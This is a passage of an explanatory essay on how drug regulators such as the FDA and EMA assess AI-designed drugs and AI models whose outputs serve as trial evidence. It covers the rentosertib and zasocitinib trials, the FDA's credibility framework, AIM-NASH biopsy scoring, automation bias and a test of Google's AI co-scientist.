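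Formal verification could have caught the fault in Ariane 5's guidance module, but only if the engineers had included the new rocket's flight path in the assumptions. A proof that the velocity always fits in its storage space on an Ariane 4 flight would have passed any proof checker, and Ariane 5 would still have destroyed itself.

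## How regulators judge a drug that a model designed

Medicines regulators require companies to run trials in people because equations cannot establish how the body will respond to a drug. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a new drug only if there is "substantial evidence" that it works. By law, this means adequate and well-controlled investigations from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug has the effect the company claims. The company must also show that the drug is safe enough for its intended use and that it can manufacture the drug to a consistent quality. These requirements are the same whether the company chose the molecule because of a chemist's theory, a lucky accident or a neural network's ranking.

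The FDA doesn't insist on knowing how the drug works either. A drug's official label has a section on its mechanism of action, and if nobody knows the mechanism, the label has to say so.

### The tests before approval

Before giving a drug to people, a company looks for harm in cells and animals. It usually tests the drug in one rodent and one other species, and checks for damage to DNA and effects on the heart, breathing and nervous system. Insilico Medicine's *TNIK Inhibitor* mentions toxicity studies in mice and dogs for rentosertib, a lung fibrosis drug that the company designed with AI. The results of such studies help a company choose a starting dose for people. The company also sends them to the FDA, which has 30 days to block the first trial.

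Trials in people then go through three phases. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* gives the FDA's rough figures for each:

| Phase | Participants | Main question | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Is it safe, and at what dose? | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Does it seem to work, and what are the side effects? | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | Does it work better than the alternative, and is it safe in many people? | 25% to 30% |

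Multiplying these figures gives a 6 or 7 percent chance that a drug gets through all three phases. In *AI in Drug Discovery*, Khairil, Koay and colleagues (2026) put the share that win approval at about 10 percent.

The phases of clinical trials tend to expose different mistakes by the model that designed the drug, and none of them requires access to the model. Phase 1 may reveal a common toxic effect that the model failed to predict. If the model picked a protein that has little to do with the disease, the drug will probably fail in Phase 2, or in Phase 3 if a small Phase 2 trial was misleading.

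The FDA's draft guidance *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (January 2025) covers AI that produces information for decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, but excludes AI used in drug discovery. This makes sense, because later tests will catch most of a discovery model's mistakes, largely at the company's expense. The exclusion depends on how the AI is used, not on the type of model. If a network predicts that a molecule won't be toxic, the guidance doesn't apply when the company uses that prediction to decide to develop the molecule, but it does apply when the company submits the prediction to justify doing fewer animal studies.

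### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

Doctors already prescribe many drugs that nobody fully understands. *Identifying mechanism-of-action targets for drugs and probes* (Gregori-Puigjané et al., 2012) cites estimates that 7 percent of approved drugs have no known primary target and that up to 18 percent lack a well-defined mechanism. These figures are old, and they depend on what counts as a well-defined mechanism, since knowing which protein a drug binds does not always explain why patients get better.

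In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, the philosopher Alex John London (2019) defends opaque AI by arguing that medical experts often can't explain why their treatments work, though critics of opaque systems tend to assume they can. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew its mechanism, and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Like the advocates of evidence-based medicine, London trusts careful testing more than a plausible explanation. He concludes that people should likewise judge opaque systems by how accurately they perform a specific task, and that preferring a less accurate system because it is easier to explain could harm patients.

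The objection that a pill and a piece of software are too different to compare is reasonable for diagnostic software, but it hardly applies to a drug that AI designed. London is writing about systems that diagnose patients or recommend treatments, which produce a new output for every patient, whereas a lithium tablet contains the same substance that doctors tested. When AI designs a drug, the model's work is over before the trial begins, and the molecule doesn't change afterwards. The objection would apply again if people took one successful drug as proof that the model's next one will work.

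Another objection is that doctors know a great deal about lithium apart from its mechanism, including which blood levels are dangerous and which other drugs interfere with it. Much of that knowledge comes from decades of use, which a new drug doesn't have. Trials also miss rare harms. If none of 300 treated patients has a particular reaction, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 100. Until a new drug has been used more widely, doctors who know its mechanism can use it to decide which organs to watch.

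The examples of aspirin and lithium also don't show that a candidate without a rationale is a good bet, because nobody counts the unexplained candidates that failed. There is evidence that a rationale helps. Minikel and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, found that drug programmes were 2.6 times as likely to succeed if human genetics linked their target to the disease. London could accept this, because it concerns which drugs deserve a trial, and the trial results can still override the rationale. But his argument assumes that the testing is thorough.

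### Rentosertib

Rentosertib is the best-documented drug for which AI proposed both the target and the molecule. It is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, lung scarring with no known cause, which existing drugs slow but do not cure.

*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes how Insilico found the target. Its software, PandaOmics, combined molecular data from patients' tissue, maps of how genes and proteins interact, and the text of publications, clinical trials and grant applications. Several methods each ranked the genes. The researchers limited the search to kinases, a large family of enzymes that switch other proteins on or off, and filtered for novel targets that a small molecule could block. A kinase called TNIK ranked first.

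To validate the software, Insilico trained its models on data from before a certain date and checked whether they predicted the targets that drug companies later pursued. This test measures how well the models predict the industry's interest, and companies pursue many targets that turn out to be useless.

The choice of TNIK was only partly opaque. The researchers used what they call a "transparency analysis" to examine what lay behind TNIK's scores, and found links to genes and processes already associated with lung scarring. Earlier work had also connected TNIK to several pathways that drive fibrosis, although nobody had studied it as a target for this disease. This evidence gave people some reason to take TNIK seriously before any trial, but a much weaker reason to think that blocking it would help a patient.

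A second program, Chemistry42, then generated molecules to block TNIK. The researchers chose the pocket where the molecule should bind and specified a hydrogen bond it should form there. They made and tested some of the proposed molecules. The early ones blocked TNIK well, but they dissolved poorly, broke down too quickly in liver preparations, and interfered with enzymes that process other drugs. Further rounds of design led to rentosertib. The researchers chose it as their candidate about 18 months after the target search began.

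The drug reduced scarring in mice and rats. It blocked TNIK more strongly than any other kinase the team measured, but at higher concentrations it also blocked others involved in fibrosis. A successful trial would therefore show that the drug works, but would not prove that it works by blocking TNIK. Genetically lowering TNIK in cells reversed some of the same changes as the drug, which supports the intended explanation. A Phase 1 trial in 78 healthy people found no safety problem that ruled out further testing.

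The Phase 2a trial enrolled 71 patients at 22 hospitals in China, and chance decided which of four groups each patient joined. Treatment lasted 12 weeks. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* (2025) gives the adverse events in each group:

| Daily treatment | Patients | Any adverse event | Serious adverse events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 17 | 70.6% | 3 patients |
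| 30 mg once | 18 | 72.2% | 2 patients |
| 30 mg twice | 18 | 83.3% | 4 patients |
| 60 mg once | 18 | 83.3% | 7 patients |

The trial mainly assessed safety. Lung capacity, the amount of air a patient can forcefully breathe out, was a secondary outcome. It rose by an average of 98.4 mL in the group taking 60 mg once a day (95 percent confidence interval, 10.9 to 185.9 mL) and fell by an average of 20.3 mL in the placebo group (95 percent confidence interval, a fall of 116.1 mL to a rise of 75.6 mL).

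The groups differed by about 119 mL. Combining their two intervals gives a rough range of −10 to 245 mL, so the trial doesn't rule out that the drug has no effect. This was also the best result of three doses, and the best of three results tends to overstate the true effect. Individual measurements were noisy too. According to *AI Meets IPF*, Insilico's own account of the trial, two patients' lung capacity differed by more than 600 mL between screening and the start of treatment, and the researchers ran an extra analysis without those two patients. An error of 600 mL in one patient moves the average of a group of 17 by about 35 mL.

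The trial also measured proteins in patients' blood. The level of one protein that helps make scar tissue fell most at the highest dose, and this fall was associated with better lung capacity. This fits the idea that the drug reduces scarring, but the analysis was exploratory and used the same few patients.

The liver findings are the main safety concern so far. PUMCH's *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* (2025), a statement from the hospital that led the trial, reports that 14.8 percent of patients had abnormal liver function, that the same share had diarrhoea, and that all adverse events resolved after patients stopped the drug. The Rundown AI's *Insilico’s AI-designed drug shows an early aging signal in lung disease patients* reports that 16 participants stopped treatment, with liver toxicity and diarrhoea among the main reasons. The hospital's statement describes no serious safety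 issues, which is hard to reconcile with the seven patients who had serious adverse events at the top dose. Three patients on placebo also had serious adverse events, so the difference could be due to chance. The gain in lung capacity could be too, so it isn't reasonable to celebrate that result while dismissing the difference in serious adverse events.

The phase 3 trial should settle much of this. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September 2026 that the first patient had received a dose. 金融界's *英矽智能候选药Rentosertib针对特发性肺纤维化的III期试验完成首例患者入组及给药* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, describes a 52-week, placebo-controlled trial of 320 patients at 47 centres in China. The main outcome is the yearly rate of decline in lung capacity, and a key secondary outcome is the time until the disease first progresses. AIAIAI.FYI reports that the trial registry lists October 2029 as the estimated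 date for the main results. All the patients will again be in China, so evidence from elsewhere has to come from other studies, such as a smaller American trial, listed in *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*, with a planned 60 patients.

### Zasocitinib and the "AI-discovered" label

By mid-November 2026, the FDA had not approved any drug discovered by AI. The closest candidate is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that Nimbus discovered and Takeda now owns. In two Phase 3 trials, 69 to 71 percent of patients on zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11 to 13 percent on placebo. A third trial compared it with deucravacitinib, an approved drug that blocks the same protein, TYK2. *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data* (Stein Gold, 2026) reports that 36.5 percent of patients on zasocitinib had completely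 clear skin, compared with 13.9 percent on deucravacitinib. *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (pharmaphorum, 2026) gives mid-March 2027 as the expected decision date.

People disagree about whether AI discovered the drug. Nimbus used machine learning and physics-based simulations to assess more than 13,000 compounds, but the drug's target, TYK2, was already known. Nimbus's president of research and development, Peter Tummino, said that "first AI-approved drug" was "not the term I would use" for a compound the company identified in 2020.

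*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* (Stańczak and Niazi, 2026) is about cancer, but it offers a useful way to sort such claims. It separates what laboratory work and conventional computation achieved, what machine learning demonstrably contributed, and what generative AI might contribute in future. Zasocitinib seems to belong partly to the first group and partly to the second. Rentosertib is more justifiably called an AI drug, but the evidence that it works is much weaker.

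The FDA doesn't need to decide whether zasocitinib counts as AI-designed, since the label has no bearing on approval. But the label does affect estimates of how often AI-designed drugs succeed, because zasocitinib would be the only one so far with successful Phase 3 trials.

### Failures and success rates

REC-994 shows how a promising early result can disappear. Recursion developed the drug for cerebral cavernous malformation, a disease in which clusters of abnormal blood vessels in the brain can bleed. The company screened known compounds, using software to look for those that made diseased cells appear healthier in images. In a Phase 2 trial of 62 patients, the drug met its main goal, which was safety. On brain scans, lesions also seemed to be shrinking at the higher dose. Longer follow-up didn't confirm the trend or show that patients functioned better. Recursion dropped the drug in May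 2025.

This is a good reason to be cautious about rentosertib, whose encouraging result also comes from a secondary outcome, measured after only 12 weeks in a small trial. Another disappointment was VRG50635, a candidate for the nerve disease ALS that did not get beyond an early-stage trial (Bilodeau, 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*).

The most quoted count of successes and failures is now old. In *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) found that 21 of 24 AI-discovered drugs had succeeded in Phase 1 and 4 of 10 in Phase 2. They considered the Phase 1 rate well above the historical average and the Phase 2 rate about the same as it.

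A plausible explanation is that AI has become good at designing molecules with the right chemical properties, but not at choosing which proteins to target. Chemists have plenty of data on how molecules dissolve and break down and which ones are toxic, and Phase 1 mostly tests the effects of these properties. Phase 2 is often the first real test of whether acting on the chosen protein treats the disease, and AI has far fewer examples of that to learn from.

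Too few AI-designed drugs have completed trials to show that they succeed more often than other drugs. With 21 successes out of 24, the true Phase 1 success rate could be from about 68 to 97 percent, a range that just includes the FDA's 70 percent for drugs in general. For Phase 2 the range is 12 to 74 percent, so AI could be making success much more likely or much less likely. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an improvement from 33 to 45 percent, researchers would need about 125 completed Phase 2 trials.

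The comparison may not be fair either. Some of these drugs were old compounds for which a company found a new use, or were aimed at familiar targets, and both kinds tend to be safer in Phase 1 whether or not AI picked them. Companies also stop programmes because they run out of money, and whoever does the count must decide whether those are failures. The count also depends on which drugs are considered AI-discovered, which is disputed.

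Newer reviews have not found that AI-assisted drugs are clearly more likely to succeed. Khairil and colleagues put their chance of approval within the industry's usual range of 8 to 12 percent and attribute most of the gains from AI to faster early work. Stańczak and Niazi wrote in October 2026 that AI had not yet reduced the failure rate in clinical trials. At present, then, regulators have little reason to think a drug is more or less likely to work because AI designed it.

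### One trial instead of two

For decades the FDA usually wanted two successful trials before it approved a drug. Eyewire's *FDA officially shifts to one trial standard for new drug approvals* explains that the second guarded against a trial succeeding by chance. In February 2026 the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, and Vinay Prasad, who ran its centre for biological products, announced a different default. *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) says that one adequate and well-controlled trial will normally be enough, together with "confirmatory evidence" from elsewhere.

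The law did not change, and as Gibson Dunn's *One and Done* points out, it has allowed approval on this basis since 1997. The FDA had already moved a long way toward relying on one pivotal trial, meaning a trial meant to support approval. According to BioPharma Dive, more than half of the 49 new medicines of 2020 had only one, though the agency may still ask for two. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that approvals since 2017 have most often rested on one study.

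With only one trial, it matters more how plausible the drug was beforehand. Under the usual threshold, a useless drug has a 2.5 percent chance of appearing to help in a trial. Suppose a drug that works has a 90 percent chance of success. The positive predictive value, here the share of successful drugs that really work, is then:

| Share of such drugs that work | After one successful trial | After two successful trials |
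|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 99.3% |
| 50% | 97% | 99.9% |

After two independent positive trials, a regulator can mostly ignore where the drug came from. After one, the chance that the drug is useless is either 3 or 20 percent, depending on how likely it was to work before the trial. Good biological reasons can move a drug from the first row towards the second. If the only reason is a score from a model with little track record, nobody knows which row applies.

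Makary answers that one trial can have the same statistical power as two, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*. This is true if the trial is large enough and the FDA sets a much stricter threshold, one that a useless drug would pass by chance once in 1,600 trials instead of once in 40. But a second trial also guards against errors not caused by chance. If the doctors in a trial can guess who is on the drug, or the patients are unusual, adding more patients to the same trial won't help.

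The confirmatory evidence is meant to make up for the missing trial. Prasad and Makary's list includes mechanistic science, animal models, results in a related disease, other drugs of the same class, data from ordinary medical care, and a second trial. Zasocitinib would have strong confirmatory evidence even without its extra trials, because deucravacitinib has already shown that blocking TYK2 treats psoriasis. Rentosertib is the first drug aimed at TNIK to be tested in people, so it has no earlier drugs of its class to support it. It would have to rely on animal studies, experiments on the mechanism, and perhaps the blood protein data from Phase 2a. PandaOmics's ranking would add very little, because the FDA would want evidence of the biology, and the ranking only predicts it.

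*Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that former FDA officials criticised how the agency developed and announced the policy. The FDA then issued a revised draft guidance, under which it will weigh how persuasive the trial is, how strong the confirmatory evidence is, how serious the disease is, and whether a further trial would be ethical and practicable, according to *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (Arnold & Porter, 2026). Makary has since left, and *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner* (Gardner, 2026) reports the latest change in leadership. The policy seems to have survived his departure so far, since *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply* (Clinical Supply Leader, 3 December 2026) was still advising companies on how to plan for it. Because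 it is a policy and not a law, a new commissioner could reverse it.

### When the mechanism stands in for a trial

For some very rare diseases, the FDA is prepared to rely on the mechanism even more. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with a gene-editing therapy made for his mutation. No company could run an ordinary trial of a drug with one possible patient. In November that year, Prasad and Makary proposed a "plausible mechanism" pathway for such cases. Under the proposal, doctors must know the specific biological defect that causes the disease and how the disease progresses without treatment. The therapy must act on that defect, there must be evidence that it reached its target, and patients must get better.

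The FDA issued draft guidance on its "plausible mechanism" framework for individualised therapies on 23 February 2026 (Arnold & Porter, *FDA Advances a “Plausible Mechanism” Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development*, 2026). The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) warns that trials will probably have few participants and that safety data may be limited at approval, so companies should plan early to collect more. *FDA ‘reset’ continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs* (Jensen, 2026) reports that the agency also announced a new plan in October for reviewing rare-disease drugs generally.

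London's defence of opaque systems is weakest here, because it relies on thorough testing and there are too few patients for that. AI could still design a therapy for this pathway. If doctors know which mutation makes a child ill, a model could propose the edit, and they could test in cells whether the edit corrects the mutation without knowing why the model proposed it. But a molecule supported only by a model's high score could not qualify, however good the model's record, because nobody could say which defect the molecule corrects.

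## When a model's output is the evidence a regulator relies on

A trial will probably expose the mistake if a model picks a molecule that doesn't work, but it may not expose the mistakes of a model that helps to run the trial or score its results, because those mistakes become part of the evidence. Suppose software scores patients' liver biopsies before and after treatment. If it mistakes some harmless effect of the drug on the tissue for healing, the trial will succeed even though the drug does nothing useful.

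Regulators see such models fairly often. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* mentions more than 500 submissions with AI components from 2016 to 2023. Companies use AI, for example, to predict how the body will process a drug or to sort reports of side effects.

### The FDA's seven steps

The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 describes how a company can establish that a model is credible for one particular context of use, meaning the specific role its output plays in answering a specific question. The company should:

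1. State the question.
2. Define the context of use, including what the model will predict, how people will use the output, and what other evidence they will have.
3. Assess the model risk.
4. Write a plan for establishing that the model is credible enough for this use.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Report the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for this use.

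The plan works rather like preregistration, especially if the company has discussed its tests and pass marks with the FDA beforehand.

If the model falls short at step 7, the company can add other kinds of evidence, test more rigorously, add training data, introduce controls that limit the damage, or try another modelling approach. Otherwise it has to revise the model's role or abandon the model. None of these options requires knowing how the model reaches its conclusions.

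### Model risk

Model risk is the possibility that a model's output leads to a wrong decision and so to harm. It combines two things. Model influence is how much the model's output contributes to the answer compared with the other evidence. Decision consequence is how bad a wrong answer would be, whatever part the model played in it. The FDA gives two hypothetical examples:

| | Drug A: who can go home? | Drug B: are the vials full enough? |
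|---|---|---|
| What the model does | Predicts each participant's risk of a life-threatening reaction | Checks images of every vial |
| Other evidence | None | Staff measure a sample from each batch |
| Model influence | High | Low |
| Decision consequence | High | High |
| Model risk | High | Medium |

In earlier trials of Drug A, every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants to send low-risk participants home, and it would rely on the model alone to identify them. If the model wrongly classifies someone as low-risk, that person could have the reaction far from a doctor.

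A wrong answer about Drug B is also serious, because a badly filled vial can lead to a wrong dose. But the staff's measurements can reveal a problem that the camera missed. The vial model carries less risk than the other model, even if it is just as unreadable, because people don't rely on it alone.

The measurements are more likely to catch a common fault than a rare one. If 5 percent of a batch is underfilled and the camera misses all of it, staff who measure 60 random vials have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one bad vial. If only one vial in 1,000 is underfilled, their chance is about 6 percent. The model is therefore still nearly the only check for isolated bad vials, and calling its influence low seems to me an understatement.

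The company testing Drug A could reduce the model's influence in a similar way, perhaps with a blood test a few hours after the dose. Suppose that, among people who will have the reaction, the model wrongly clears 5 percent and the blood test misses 20 percent. If the two errors are unrelated, 1 percent get past both. If the test tends to miss the same people as the model, up to 5 percent could get past both, in which case the test would have added nothing. A test that relies on the same laboratory values as the model might well have this problem.

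### What the FDA asks for instead of the model's reasons

The FDA accepts that it may be difficult to understand how a model reaches its conclusions, and asks the company for "methodological transparency" about how it built and tested the model. For a high-risk model, the company may have to describe the inputs, the architecture, the training method, where the data came from, who labelled them and how, and why they suit the intended use. It should also give a rationale for choosing that type of model, though not for any particular output. For some low-risk models, the FDA may want very little of this information.

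The test data should be independent of the development data, for example from a different clinical trial, another health system or other batches of the product. The company should report the model's performance with confidence intervals, explain how well the test data match the conditions in which people will use the model, and describe the model's limitations. If people will work with the model, the company should test the people and the model together.

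The FDA wants stricter pass marks for riskier models but doesn't set any numbers. For Drug A, a strict pass mark could be hard to meet. To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the people it sends home will have the reaction, the company would need test data on about 3,000 low-risk people, none of whom had the reaction, and few drugs have that much trial data before approval.

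A model that passes can still get worse. For instance, a new supplier's glass might reflect light differently, so that the camera measures the level in the vials incorrectly. Some models also update automatically as new data arrive. The FDA therefore expects manufacturers to monitor performance, decide in advance what will trigger a retest, and report changes that affect performance.

Monitoring is easier for the vials, because staff keep measuring samples. With Drug A, the company stops closely observing the people the model might be wrong about. The company could keep a random few of the low-risk participants in hospital to check, though this would cost some money and be inconvenient.

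### European rules and black-box models

The EMA's *Reflection paper on the use of AI in the medicinal product lifecycle* (2024) uses two labels where the FDA uses one scale. A system has "high patient risk" if it affects patients' safety and "high regulatory impact" if it has a substantial effect on a regulator's decision. A model that recommends doses gets both labels, and doctors need another way to choose the dose in case it fails. The paper also covers drug discovery, which the FDA's draft leaves out, but only where a discovery model's results become part of the evidence for the drug.

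The EMA is strictest about pivotal trials. If a model has a high impact, for example because it helps measure the main outcome, the company should first test it on data collected after the model was built, from a setting or population like the one in which people will use it. Later data is a stronger safeguard than data from another hospital, because the model can't have trained on results that didn't exist yet. The company must freeze the model before anyone finds out which patients received the drug, and the model must not learn during the trial. If the company later makes an unplanned change to the model or the data processing, the EMA treats the analysis as exploratory, and the analysis can no longer confirm that the drug works. After approval, the EMA may allow models that sort reports of side effects to keep learning.

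The EMA prefers transparent models. It may accept a black-box model if the developer can show that transparent ones are not accurate or robust enough. The developer then has to provide details of the model's design, training and testing, and a plan for monitoring it and managing the risks. Where possible, the EMA also wants explanations from tools that estimate how much each input contributed to the output.

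The FDA's draft contains no such preference. I think the EMA's condition is reasonable, because it takes little effort to train a simple model on the same data and see how much worse it does. The explanations are less valuable. They could reveal that a model relies on something irrelevant, like the snow behind the huskies, but a plausible explanation doesn't show that the model is accurate.

In January 2026 the two agencies published ten shared principles, each a sentence or two long, in EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026). The agencies call for human-centred design, validation in proportion to risk, compliance with existing standards, a clear context of use, experts in both the AI and its application, well-documented data, sound model design, tests of the complete system, monitoring over time, and plain-language information for users. The principles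 are less demanding on black-box models than the EMA's own paper, since developers only have to consider interpretability and explainability alongside predictive performance.

In early December 2026, almost two years after publishing its seven steps in draft, the FDA had not made them final, and its page for the document marks it "Not for implementation". EMWA's *CORE Ref LinkedIn June2026 News Summary* (2026) reports that the agency finalised a guidance called M15 in June 2026, but that covers model-informed drug development in general. Tala Fakhouri, a contact for the draft who has since left the FDA, told PharmaVoice in July that even the fastest guidance would probably take a year, which is "very slow" in the age of AI. A final version wouldn't bind companies either, because FDA guidance is only a recommendation unless it cites a law or regulation.

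### AIM-NASH

The EMA and the FDA have both accepted AIM-NASH, a tool that uses neural networks to score liver biopsies. PathAI developed it for trials of drugs against MASH (formerly called NASH), a disease in which fat and inflammation damage the liver. The EMA qualified the tool in February 2025 and the FDA did so that December. Qualification means that the agency accepts the method for a stated context of use, so a drug company using it that way doesn't have to make the whole case for it again.

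Pathologists score a liver biopsy for fat (0 to 3), inflammation (0 to 3), cell swelling known as ballooning (0 to 2), and scarring (0 to 4). Even experts often disagree, especially about inflammation and ballooning, and years of training haven't solved the problem. The disagreement makes drugs harder to test. Suppose 40 percent of patients improve on a drug and 20 percent on placebo, but the scoring gets one patient in five wrong at random. The trial will then show about 44 percent improving on the drug and 32 percent on placebo. The difference shrinks from 20 points to 12, and the trial needs roughly three times as many patients to detect it.

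EMA's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) describes how PathAI built the tool. Pathologists marked features on biopsy images, and PathAI used about 500,000 small patches of these images to train a network that labels each pixel. It trained further networks on scores from ten expert liver pathologists to turn the pattern of labelled features into scores. The models then had to meet preset criteria, first on an internal test set and then on a held-out one. Once they had, PathAI locked them and began the formal validation.

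For most of the validation, PathAI compared the tool with a "ground truth" from a panel. Two pathologists scored each biopsy, and a third decided if they disagreed. Other pathologists scored the same biopsies individually, and PathAI compared their agreement with the panel to the tool's. The measure of agreement was a weighted kappa, which is

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\text{average difference between the two sets of scores}}{\text{average difference expected by chance}}.$$

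A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. Suppose two readers score ballooning in 100 biopsies, and each gives 30 biopsies a score of 0, 40 a score of 1 and 30 a score of 2. By chance, their scores would differ by 0.84 points on average. If they agree on 62 biopsies, differ by one point on 34 and differ by two on 4, the average difference is 0.42, half the difference expected by chance, so kappa is 0.5. Kappa is lower than the 62 percent agreement rate because the readers would have agreed on about a third of the biopsies by chance.

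In the final stage, which tested the tool as trials would use it, AIM-NASH did better than individual pathologists on inflammation and ballooning. On fat and scarring it was "non-inferior", meaning that any disadvantage was smaller than a margin fixed in advance. The improvement was therefore clearest on the features that pathologists find hardest to score consistently. But the ground truth was still pathologists' judgement, so the comparison can't reveal mistakes that the panel and the tool share, or establish that a better score means a healthier patient.

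A locked model should give the same image the same score every time, whereas a pathologist may score it differently on a second look. The image itself can vary, however, and the EMA's qualification covers only slides from one type of scanner. It also covers only the current version of the tool, so PathAI would have to produce new validation data after a major change and might need a new qualification. Companies that use the tool in a trial must document even minor changes when they apply for approval.

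Random errors mostly make a real effect harder to see. An error that occurs more often in treated patients is worse. If a drug removes fat and the tool tends to overlook inflammation in less fatty tissue, the drug will seem to reduce inflammation. Good agreement with a panel on ordinary biopsies wouldn't rule this out. Researchers had rescored several completed trials with the tool, and the EMA concluded that it made the results clearer without introducing bias. That is some reassurance, but a drug that works in a new way could still cause tissue changes that didn't occur in any of those trials.

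### Whether human approval is a real check

One pathologist confirms that the biopsy is usable, looks for anything else of note, and makes the final decision to accept or reject each AIM-NASH score. The tool highlights the regions where it found each feature, so the pathologist can see, for example, which cells it counted as swollen.

The pathologist's judgment is less independent than the vial measurements, because the pathologist sees the tool's answer when judging it. People tend to accept a computer's suggestion even when they would have spotted the mistake on their own, which psychologists call automation bias. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the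 right rating about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20 percent of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82 to 46 percent.

The experiment compared good advice with bad advice, so it didn't measure how well the radiologists do with no advice. Scoring a biopsy is also a different task. Still, more than half of the wrong suggestions misled even the very experienced radiologists, so a specialist's signature alone is weak evidence that a score is correct.

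Nor do good results from the pathologist and the tool together show that the pathologist is catching errors. Suppose a tool scores 80 out of 100 biopsies correctly, and three pathologists review its scores:

| Pathologist | Wrong scores corrected | Correct scores spoiled | Correct after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 of 20 | 0 of 80 | 80 |
| Corrects half the errors | 10 of 20 | 4 of 80 | 86 |
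| Often overrules the tool wrongly | 5 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 77 |

If pathologists working alone get 70 right, all three combinations do better, even the one where the review does nothing and the one where it does harm. To find out whether the review helps, researchers have to look separately at the cases the tool got wrong and the cases it got right. PathAI tested AIM-NASH both with and without a pathologist's supervision, which is a good start. The FDA's request to test the human-AI team would be more useful if the agency specifically asked for the team's error rate in each of these two groups of cases.

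The choice of comparison also matters because AIM-NASH assists a single pathologist, whereas trials usually use a panel of two, with a third to settle disagreements. Using the tool this way can therefore remove a second, independent human opinion. A trial could restore some of that independence by having the pathologist score a random sample of biopsies before seeing the tool's scores. It could also slip in a few biopsies with deliberately wrong scores and count how many the pathologist rejects, as long as someone removes those scores before the analysis.

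## Laboratory tests and independent replication

Regulators can insist on independent test data, but most scientific claims never reach a regulator. Their first test is usually an experiment in one laboratory, often with the AI's developers on the team. What the experiment establishes depends on how many proposals the AI made, how many people tried, what they compared the results with, who ran the experiment, and whether anyone has repeated it. Repeating it can mean reproduction, which runs the same analysis on the same data to check the reported result, or replication, which tests the claim again with new data. Much of the checking that people cite in support of AI discoveries is reproduction.

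### The AI co-scientist and the borrowed tails

Google's AI co-scientist is a group of language-model agents that generate, debate and rank hypotheses. Its best-known success concerns cf-PICIs, pieces of DNA that carry genes for antibiotic resistance from one bacterium to another. A cf-PICI makes its own protein shell, but to get into a cell it needs a tail from a phage, a virus that infects bacteria. Each kind of phage infects only a narrow range of bacteria, yet cf-PICIs are found in many species. José Penadés, Tiago Dias da Costa and their colleagues found that the shells can take tails from different phages (Imperial College London, *‘Microbial piracy’ uncovers new way to fight drug-resistant infections*).

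Gottweis, Penadés and colleagues (2025) tested the co-scientist on a question they had already answered, before they published the answer. *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* explains that they chose such a question because validating a new hypothesis can take decades. According to *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, the system took two days, and its top-ranked hypothesis matched their finding that cf-PICIs interact with diverse phage tails. Penadés was so surprised that he wrote to Google to ask whether it had access to his computer.

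The system did not have the unpublished result, but it had a lot of other help. Horizons' *Large language models* reports that the researchers supplied their question, introduction and list of references. The New Scientist article *Can Google's new research assistant AI give scientists 'superpowers'?* adds that the material included the team's own 2023 paper, which had already described how these elements steal phage tails to spread. In 2023 the team thought that a cf-PICI could only take tails from a phage infecting the same cell, but they later learned that it can also pick up tails outside the cell. "Everything was already published, but in different bits," Penadés told the magazine. The system may even have done well because it overlooked the same-cell limitation that had held the researchers back.

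The missing step was therefore fairly short. The test was still better than asking about a published finding, but it was only one question, and people who knew the answer wrote the introduction. Someone who knows that tails are the solution may well give them more space. A more informative test would use dozens of such questions, including some whose answers contradict the earlier papers, and would give the same pages to microbiologists who hadn't heard the result. Maria Liakata, a professor of natural language processing, told Horizons that the study was "more of a showcase paper".

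The experiment tested the system, not the hypothesis, which Penadés's team had already confirmed in the laboratory. Penadés told the Spanish university CEU UCH that his group was working on the other hypotheses the system produced. Testing those will reveal more about the system, because nobody knew the answers in advance.

### Two drug targets for liver scarring

Gary Peltz's laboratory at Stanford tested the co-scientist against a human, which people rarely do. Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, asked it how chemical changes that switch genes on and off might contribute to liver scarring. It suggested blocking three proteins, HDAC, BRD4 and DNMT1. Peltz chose two other targets from the literature. The team then treated organoids, tiny pieces of human liver tissue grown from stem cells, with a protein that causes scarring, and tested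 drugs against all five targets on them.

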